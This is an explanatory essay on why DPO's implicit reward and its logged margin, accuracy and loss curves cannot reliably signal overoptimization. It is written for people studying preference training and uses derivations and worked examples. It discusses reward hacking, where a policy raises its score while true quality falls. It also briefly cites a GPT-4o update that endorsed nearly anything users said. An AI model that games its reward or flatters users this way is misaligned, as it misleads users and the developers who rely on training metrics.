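# How reliable the DPO implicit reward is as a sign of overoptimization

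## What the DPO implicit reward is and what overoptimization means

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which an annotator preferred one response to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the separate scoring model, but the trained language model still implies a score for every response, called the *implicit reward*. Training software logs summaries of this score throughout a run.

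When a DPO run goes too far, the model's outputs get worse while the logged implicit reward numbers keep improving. People who run DPO tend to read rising numbers as progress. Whether the implicit reward can give any warning of the decline depends on what it measures.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model* is a frozen model, usually the policy as it was when this training began, that serves as a baseline for the policy's probabilities.

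### Preference pairs and the objective

An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one. Call the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The pick gives an order and no scores. To get from orders to scores, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

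$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each predicted to win 50% of the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward.

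Given some reward function, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures in nats how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta sets how heavily each nat is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

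### From the objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution to this objective. Lambert goes through it line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

Write the KL divergence out as an average, then divide the whole objective by $-\beta$. Maximizing becomes minimizing, and the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

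This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and whatever sits in the denominator. The denominator is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that high-reward responses gain weight. It isn't a proper distribution, because its values don't sum to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

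The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. The policy doesn't affect $\log Z(x)$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way in practice, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

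$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards, so it drops out:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

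Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With beta at 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.731 and B 0.269. Beta times the log-ratio is then 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B. Both values are below the true rewards by $\log Z = 0.620$, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference in true reward. Lowering beta to 0.1 weakens the KL penalty, so the best policy gives A a probability of more than 0.9999, and its KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.11 to 0.69 nats.

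The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and asks it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs, in which $\lambda_\theta(y)$ is the policy's log-ratio for response $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda_\theta(y_w) - \lambda_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \lambda_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

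DPO minimizes its loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset, so the policy generates no text during training. The gradient from each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight equal to $\sigma$ of the rejected reward minus the chosen reward. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the chosen reward rises relative to the rejected one. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss a little further.

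The derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that training finds the optimum. A real policy, partway through training on a finite set of preference pairs, is not $\pi^*$ for the annotators' true reward. Its log-ratio can still be computed and called a reward, but the derivation no longer guarantees that it matches the annotators' preferences.

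### What the trainer logs

The implicit reward of a response is beta times the log-ratio in the loss:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO implicit reward is positive if the response is more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The reward omits the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term. This omission doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it makes comparisons between prompts unreliable. For example, a reward of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another does not mean that the first response is better.

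Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, lists four logged quantities that come from this formula. `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. `rewards/margins` is the average *reward margin*, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. `rewards/accuracies` is the *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. All four are computed on responses in the dataset, not on text the policy generates.

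The following example uses invented numbers for one pair. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), so values in the tens are normal even for a short answer.

| Response | Log-prob., policy | Log-prob., reference | Log-ratio | Reward at beta 0.1 | Reward at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −58 | −60 | +2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
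| Rejected | −55 | −50 | −5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

At beta 0.1 the margin is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. The Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, and the loss is $-\log 0.668 = 0.403$. The chosen response has the higher reward, so the pair counts as correct and adds a 1 to the average that gives reward accuracy. It counts as correct even though the policy gives the rejected response a higher log-probability (−55) than the chosen one (−58), because reward accuracy compares changes from the reference model, not the probabilities themselves.

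On the first step of a run that starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so all rewards and margins are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Accuracy at this step depends on how the software treats ties. Under Hugging Face's wording, a tie is not a win, so accuracy would be 0. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a win, which gives 0.5.

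### What beta does to the numbers

The last column of the table uses the same two models and the same pair, with only the multiplier changed. The margin rises from 0.7 to 3.5 and the loss falls from 0.403 to 0.030, even though the policy is the same. Accuracy does not change, because multiplying two rewards by the same positive number preserves their order.

In a real comparison, beta also changes where training ends up. Lambert explains that a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move away and potentially overoptimize. At the optimum, then, a larger beta means the policy moves less, though a newcomer could easily infer the opposite from Hugging Face's description of beta as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". Suppose annotators would prefer one response to another 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal margin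 is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39, whatever beta is. To produce that margin, the log-ratios must differ by 13.9 nats at beta 0.1 but by only 2.8 nats at beta 0.5. Two runs can therefore log the same margin even though one policy has moved five times as far on that pair as the other.

Raw margins from runs with different betas are not comparable. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, so the same change in probability would produce a logged reward five times larger in the summarization runs. Dividing a margin by its beta converts it to nats, which makes the units match, but the result still measures how much the model's probabilities moved on the dataset's pairs, not the quality of its outputs.

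Scaling can also differ within a single log. Thinking Machines, a company that offers model training as a service, includes a sample DPO log in its guide with a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide describes the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but that difference is 0.0215, about ten times the printed margin. The logged loss of 0.684 is consistent only with the larger figure. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average loss over a batch can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, which is 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.682 for a margin of 0.0215. If the numbers all describe the same batch, the printed margin includes an extra factor of 0.1. The same check takes a minute on an unfamiliar trainer.

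### Implicit and explicit reward models

An *explicit reward model* is what classical RLHF trains in its middle stage: a separate model with a scalar output that learns from preference pairs to score responses. Its usual form is a language model with a small addition. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector of internal activations $h_{x,y}$, and a linear head, a single trained vector $u$, turns those activations into one number:

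$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Razin and colleagues stress that an explicit reward model differs little from the implicit reward. Both can start from the same language model, learn from the same preference pairs and minimize the same loss, the negative log of $\sigma$ applied to the reward gap. They differ only in how they compute the score. The explicit reward model applies a linear head to the hidden activations, while the implicit reward uses the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens.

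Raising the implicit reward of a response means raising its probability under the policy, because the reward is the response's log-probability times a fixed multiplier, plus a fixed offset. An explicit reward model's score for a response can change without making any policy more likely to generate it. Researchers can also freeze an explicit reward model and use it to score successive checkpoints on the same scale, whereas the implicit reward changes with every update to the policy.

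### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is further training that improves the measure being optimized while the true quality of the outputs falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the term as one of several near-synonyms for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the problem to the basic design of RLHF, in which the reward signal is at best a proxy for what people want, so optimizing it needs restraint.

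The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimized against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell.

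They plotted the gold score against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $d$, and found that simple curves fit it well. For reinforcement learning the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the early gain and the second is the damage that accumulates with distance. For best-of-n sampling the curve is $d\,(a - b\,d)$, which peaks at $d = a/2b$. Proxies that had learned from more comparisons gave better gold scores and a milder decline.

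Random noise can explain part of the gap between proxy and gold. If the proxy is the true reward plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise that happens to be positive, so the true reward is lower than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues showed that if the noise is well-behaved and independent of the true reward, the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. A fall in the true reward requires a more serious problem, such as errors that grow as the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, or a proxy that rewards a feature such as length that merely accompanied quality in that data.

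KL divergence is the horizontal axis in these plots, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare overoptimization across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both in reaching the peak and in going past it. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting either score. How much overoptimization a given KL divergence indicates also depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further brings no additional gain and may do harm. In their model, ten times as much preference data supports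 only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Their experiments did not include DPO, so the formula can't be assumed to give the limit for a DPO run.

Outside controlled experiments, developers have no gold score to check, so the decline can go unnoticed. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user told it. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it on April 28. By Lambert's account, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

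In RLHF, one curve tracks the score a proxy model gives to fresh samples from the policy, and the other tracks the true quality that the proxy approximates. DPO has no proxy model and draws no samples during training, but its performance can also fall as training continues. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop late in one run and asked whether it was overoptimization. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with DPO and two related methods. They measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the policy's response to a baseline response. Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, much as the gold score had in RLHF, and the decline often began before the first pass through the dataset was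 complete. They called this "puzzling" because on paper DPO only fits a reward function by supervised learning.

Overoptimization is therefore as much a danger in DPO as in RLHF, but it is harder to detect. In RLHF, one can compare the proxy's scores for new samples with an outside judgment and see the two diverge. The nearest equivalent in a DPO log is the implicit reward, which covers only the dataset's responses, and one of the two probabilities in its formula comes from the policy whose quality is in doubt.

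## Why the implicit reward cannot check its own policy

If a policy becomes more likely to produce bad responses, the implicit reward of those responses rises too. Two short derivations show that the implicit reward therefore cannot reveal a decline in the policy's quality.

### An average that measures distance

Suppose someone treats the implicit reward like an ordinary reward model: sample responses from the current policy, score each one, and take the average. For a given prompt, with $\lambda_\theta(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio, the result is

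$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\lambda_\theta(y)\big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

A policy's average implicit reward on its own samples is beta times its KL divergence from the reference model. This formula does not include the annotators' true reward. At beta 0.1, a policy that has moved 20 nats from the reference model has an average reward of 2, whether it moved towards excellent answers or gibberish. The average is zero for the reference model itself and positive for any other policy, so any policy that differs from the reference looks like an improvement.

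On responses sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is instead $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. In their paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the implicit reward of chosen responses often falls during training. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO starts, so those responses are roughly a sample from it, and their average reward should fall as the policy moves away from the reference model.

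The policy's distance from the reference model is somewhat informative, because win rate tends to rise and then fall as this KL divergence grows. But the average implicit reward doesn't show where win rate peaks or whether the policy has passed that point.

### Every policy is optimal under its own reward

The RLHF objective subtracts a KL penalty from the average reward, so perhaps the penalized score is more informative. Take the implicit reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and use it to score any policy $q$:

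$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The reference model cancels out of the penalized score, which is at most zero and reaches zero only when $q$ is $\pi_\theta$. So every policy, even a network with random weights, is the unique optimum of its own implicit reward, and its penalized score is exactly zero at every checkpoint. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the full derivation and adds that a prompt-dependent constant in the reward would replace the zero with that constant, without changing which policy is optimal.

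The implicit reward cannot check its own policy because of how Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO. Many reward functions predict the same preferences and differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. DPO's formula picks the one for which the normalizing sum $Z(x)$ equals 1, and the optimal policy for that reward is the model being trained. This lets DPO skip reinforcement learning, but it also removes a check that RLHF has, where a policy can score badly under a separately trained reward model.

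Freezing the reward from one checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. If the reward comes from checkpoint A and we use it to test a later checkpoint B, B's penalized score is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B\,\|\,\pi_A)$, which is negative whenever B differs from A, even if B is much better.

### What the preference pairs leave open

Both results hold for any policy, however it was obtained. DPO fits its policy to annotators' choices, so the data tie the implicit reward to real preferences, but only for the responses that annotators compared.

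Rafailov and colleagues explain this with linear algebra. They write the policy as a vector of log-ratios, with one entry for each possible response to each possible prompt. A preference pair is then a vector with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of the two vectors is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and the DPO loss depends on the log-ratios only through these differences. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, while a dataset has perhaps tens of thousands of pairs, so most changes to the log-ratios leave the loss unchanged.

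The proposition has two conditions. It must be possible to change the log-probabilities of responses in the dataset without changing any of the compared differences, and every prompt must have at least one response that is not in the dataset. Given a policy that minimizes the loss, one can then move probability from responses in the dataset to responses outside it without changing the loss, which gives infinitely many such minimizers.

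In one example, a prompt has three responses and two conflicting annotations: one prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. If $m$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the total loss is $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 0$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches this minimum and never produces $y_3$, the response that neither annotation covers. The policy (0, 0, 1), which always produces $y_3$, also reaches the minimum if we treat it as the limit of policies that give $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same tiny probability.

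Lowering both members of a single pair by the same amount is enough to satisfy the first condition, which Rafailov and colleagues call the harder one. They use the conflict to satisfy it, but the conflict is unnecessary for that. It matters because it gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, whereas with one unopposed annotation the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is just as unconstrained on unseen responses, but a wrong score there does no harm until someone optimizes a policy against it. In DPO, a wrong score for an unseen response means the policy already gives that response the wrong probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, any probability the compared responses lose goes to other responses.

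### A run that gets worse as its log improves

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses: a chosen one with true quality 1, a rejected one with true quality 0.5, and a third, absent from the dataset, with true quality 0. Beta is 0.1.

| | Reference | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen (quality 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Probability of rejected (quality 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
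| Probability of other (quality 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.949 |
| Implicit reward of chosen | 0 | 0.069 | −0.139 |
| Implicit reward of rejected | 0 | −0.069 | −0.530 |
| Implicit reward of other (not logged) | 0 | −0.018 | 0.046 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.139 | 0.391 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.517 |
| Reward accuracy | tie | 100% | 100% |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.117 | 0.360 |
| Average implicit reward, own samples | 0 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
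| KL-penalized score under own reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected true quality | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

For checkpoint B, the chosen reward is 0.1 × log(0.05/0.2) = −0.139 and the rejected reward is 0.1 × log(0.001/0.2) = −0.530. The margin between them is 0.391, and the loss is −log σ(0.391) = 0.517. Expected quality is 0.05 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.05.

From A to B, the margin nearly triples, the loss falls and accuracy stays at 100%, but expected quality drops from 0.45 to 0.05, below the reference model's 0.30. The average implicit reward over the policy's own samples also triples, and B's implicit reward is highest for the worst of the three responses.

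Scoring each checkpoint with the other's reward gives the result predicted above. Under A's reward, A's penalized score is 0 and B's is −0.050. Under B's reward, B's is 0 and A's is −0.097. An observer with only these four numbers would have no reason to pick A over B.

One logged number, the chosen reward, does look worse, falling from 0.069 to −0.139. The drop means that the chosen response lost probability, but it doesn't show where that probability went. If the third response had a true quality of 2 instead of 0, every row of the table except the last would stay the same, and expected quality would rise from 1.45 at A to 1.95 at B.

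The margin doesn't determine the policy either. Suppose a policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.692, 0.014 and 0.294. The chosen response is 50 times as probable as the rejected one, as at checkpoint B, so the margin, loss and accuracy are the same as B's. The policy's expected quality is 0.70.

If training could adjust a separate score for each response, and a softmax turned those scores into probabilities, gradient descent from the reference model would lead to that better policy. It would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the third's unchanged. A language model can't adjust each response separately because they all depend on the same weights, so an update aimed at one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

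Two studies of very simple models with shared weights, one an experiment and the other a proof, found behavior more like checkpoint B's. In the experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. The dataset was a single preference between two paths. They fine-tuned the network on the preferred path and then ran DPO. During DPO, both paths in the pair lost probability, and some paths outside the data gained a substantial share.

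Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyzed an even simpler policy, which scores a text only by how often each word occurs in it. They proved that gradient descent on one preference pair keeps lowering an upper bound on the chosen response's probability, provided the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word. Probability shifts to a text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. If annotators prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat", that text is "cat cat cat". Real language models also take word order into account, but the proof shows that the DPO loss itself does not prevent this shift.

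### When the implicit reward does recover the true one

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO as a projection of the annotators' true reward function onto the set of implicit reward functions that the policy's parameters can produce. With unlimited data from Bradley-Terry annotators, DPO finds the function in that set whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often the data compare it. If the set contains the true reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, DPO finds it, and the policy is the one that RLHF would have found.

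The data must also cover every response. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), even with infinitely many comparisons between responses from a fixed source, the DPO solution can be anything on outputs that the source never produces. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage to converge to the optimal policy. Roughly, this means that no policy under consideration may make any response vastly more probable than the reference model does. With only partial coverage, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes this divergence. RLHF avoids this because it measures the divergence on fresh samples from the policy.

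The agreement extends from individual pairs to the whole policy only if a chain of compared pairs also links every two responses to the same prompt. Many preference datasets have one pair per prompt, which links two responses and leaves out the rest.

Fisch and colleagues prove a recovery result that needs no Bradley-Terry assumption. Suppose the true reward is known, and the policy is trained with a loss that matches differences in its implicit reward to differences in the true reward. If the training distribution covers every pair of possible responses and the reference model gives every response some probability, the policy that minimizes this loss also maximizes the RLHF objective. The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which no real model can do.

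Gopalan and colleagues argue that this last requirement fails in practice. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan describes the ideal as a "tabular" model, in which one can change each output probability independently of the others. Even a model with billions of weights has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so the true reward will usually lie outside the set of rewards the policy can express, which makes DPO a misspecified estimator. DPO then projects the true reward onto that set, and the result depends on which pairs annotators happened to compare.

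Their example has one adjustable weight, $\theta$. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$, all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, training raises $\theta$ because the first has the higher true reward. With beta at 1, $\theta$ settles close to 1, where the difference in implicit reward between the two matches the true difference. But raising $\theta$ also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three, from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls to 0.85.

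The labels here are sound and unlimited in number, and the optimizer has found the true minimum. The implicit reward is almost perfectly calibrated on the pairs that make up nearly all the data. The reference model is uniform, which gives the best possible coverage, so coverage alone isn't enough. If most of the comparisons had been between the first response and the second, training would have moved $\theta$ to about −0.5 and raised the expected reward to about 1.20.

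The general analysis behind this example assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy near the reference model. Typical runs use values such as 0.1 and move much further from it, so we can't use the analysis to tell how much damage misspecification does in those runs. An experiment by Gopalan and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that misspecification matters. They added auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and tested how often the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose 32% relative to the base model, compared with 14% for ordinary DPO, though the extra variables may also have helped for other reasons.

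### A gain over a poor starting point

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, look for trouble in the reference model. Define a model's log-probability gap on a pair as the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the one it gives the rejected response. The optimal RLHF policy satisfies

$$\text{gap of optimal policy} = \text{gap of reference model} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

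Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, a gap of −10. If the true rewards differ by 0.7 and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy's gap is −10 + 7 = −3, so it still produces the rejected response about 20 times as often as the chosen one. For it to produce the chosen response more often, the true rewards would have to differ by more than 1, which corresponds to annotators favoring the chosen response more than 73% of the time.

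Yang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if the optimal policy prefers the chosen response on every pair. The algebra that turns a reward difference into a difference of log-ratios works whatever the sign of the gap, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and RLHF would both arrive at −3 in this example. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's optimum would prefer the rejected response here, and they regard this as a correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

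Their analysis is more useful for interpreting the margin, which measures improvement over the reference model. A DPO run can lower its loss on a pair throughout training without the policy ever making the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. They add that the policy can get stuck in this state because the gradient weakens as the margin grows. How much it weakens depends on the reference model. For a reference gap of −10, the weight on the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 when the policy gives both responses equal probability, which is only a mild slowdown. For a reference gap of −50, it falls to 0.007.

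### Rewards that grow without limit

When annotators sometimes disagree about a pair, the optimal reward margin is finite. But a dataset usually records only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference is 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite reward margin.

Fisch and colleagues analyze DPO assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a free parameter for each response. Then for any positive beta, minimizing the loss drives the margin on every pair to infinity. The rejected responses end up with zero probability. The chosen ones can have any probability above zero, however small, and the rest can go to responses that never appear in the data.

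A larger beta slows this process but doesn't change where it ends. Lowering the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes an implicit reward margin of 4.6, which means the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 46 nats at beta 0.1 or 9.2 nats at beta 0.5. In the RLHF objective, beta weights a KL penalty that applies to everything the policy might write, whereas the DPO loss includes only the compared responses.

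Their assumption of one free parameter per response can be reconciled with the view of Gopalan and colleagues that the problem is policies having too few parameters, though the two seem contradictory. A large model can have far more parameters than its dataset has pairs and still far fewer than there are possible responses. It can then fit every recorded preference as closely as training time allows, but it cannot set the probabilities of unseen responses independently.

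The margin can grow without new evidence, because once a policy ranks a pair correctly, further training widens the margin using the same single judgment. Fisch and colleagues propose training an explicit reward model first and fitting the implicit reward to its scores. Those scores are finite, so the policy has a target it can reach, but errors in the reward model carry over into the policy.

### Do held-out pairs provide an independent check?

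Computing the margin and accuracy on held-out preference pairs provides information that the training pairs don't, because the policy can't have memorized the held-out judgments. If held-out accuracy falls while training accuracy rises, the policy is fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

However, held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so an earlier model or a person wrote their responses. These pairs test whether the policy's log-ratios rank those responses correctly, but not what the policy now writes. In the three-response example, a fresh annotator who compared the chosen and rejected responses would agree with the original label. Checkpoint B would therefore score 100% on this held-out test, with a larger margin than A, even though it produces the worthless third response 95% of the time.

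A held-out pair containing the chosen response and the third response would reveal the difference between the checkpoints. Checkpoint A ranks the pair correctly, with implicit rewards of 0.069 for the chosen response and −0.018 for the third. Checkpoint B ranks it incorrectly, with −0.139 and 0.046. But someone would have to know to include the third response, and the practical way to find it is to sample from B. An annotator who judges that sample learns directly that the response is bad, so the implicit reward adds no information.

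Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a related limit on fixed test sets. An attempt to remove a single bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers, may succeed, shift the bias onto another feature, or overcorrect and lower true quality. These outcomes can look identical under every score computed on a fixed set of prompts and responses, including ranking accuracy, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. Evaluating the optimized policy's own responses and tracking features other than the one being corrected is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This holds for both RLHF and DPO.

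In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by reinforcement learning with a length penalty gave shorter answers, as intended, but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, where the candidate answers are given, didn't change.

The theorem is about edits to a reward, but DPO overoptimization can happen without such an edit. The test set has the same limitation in both cases, because its responses stay fixed while the policy's output changes. High held-out accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the policy's new responses are good, although low accuracy is good evidence of a problem. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the policy's win rate.

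## Reading margin, accuracy and loss curves

Some researchers use the logged curves to decide which checkpoint of a DPO run to keep. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, a study of how to build small aligned models, Cha and Cho (2025) trained SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 360 million parameters and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward margin.

Training ran for 2,000 rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote 128 short texts, which made 64 pairs. A separate model stood in for the annotators and labelled the text to which it assigned the higher probability in each pair as chosen. The policy then took 16 gradient steps on the new pairs. The chosen and rejected rewards both rose, but the chosen reward rose faster, so the margin widened. Then margin and accuracy both fell sharply. The policy had started repeating the same few sentences, so the two texts in a pair were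 almost identical. Their log-ratios were therefore almost equal, which put the margin close to zero.

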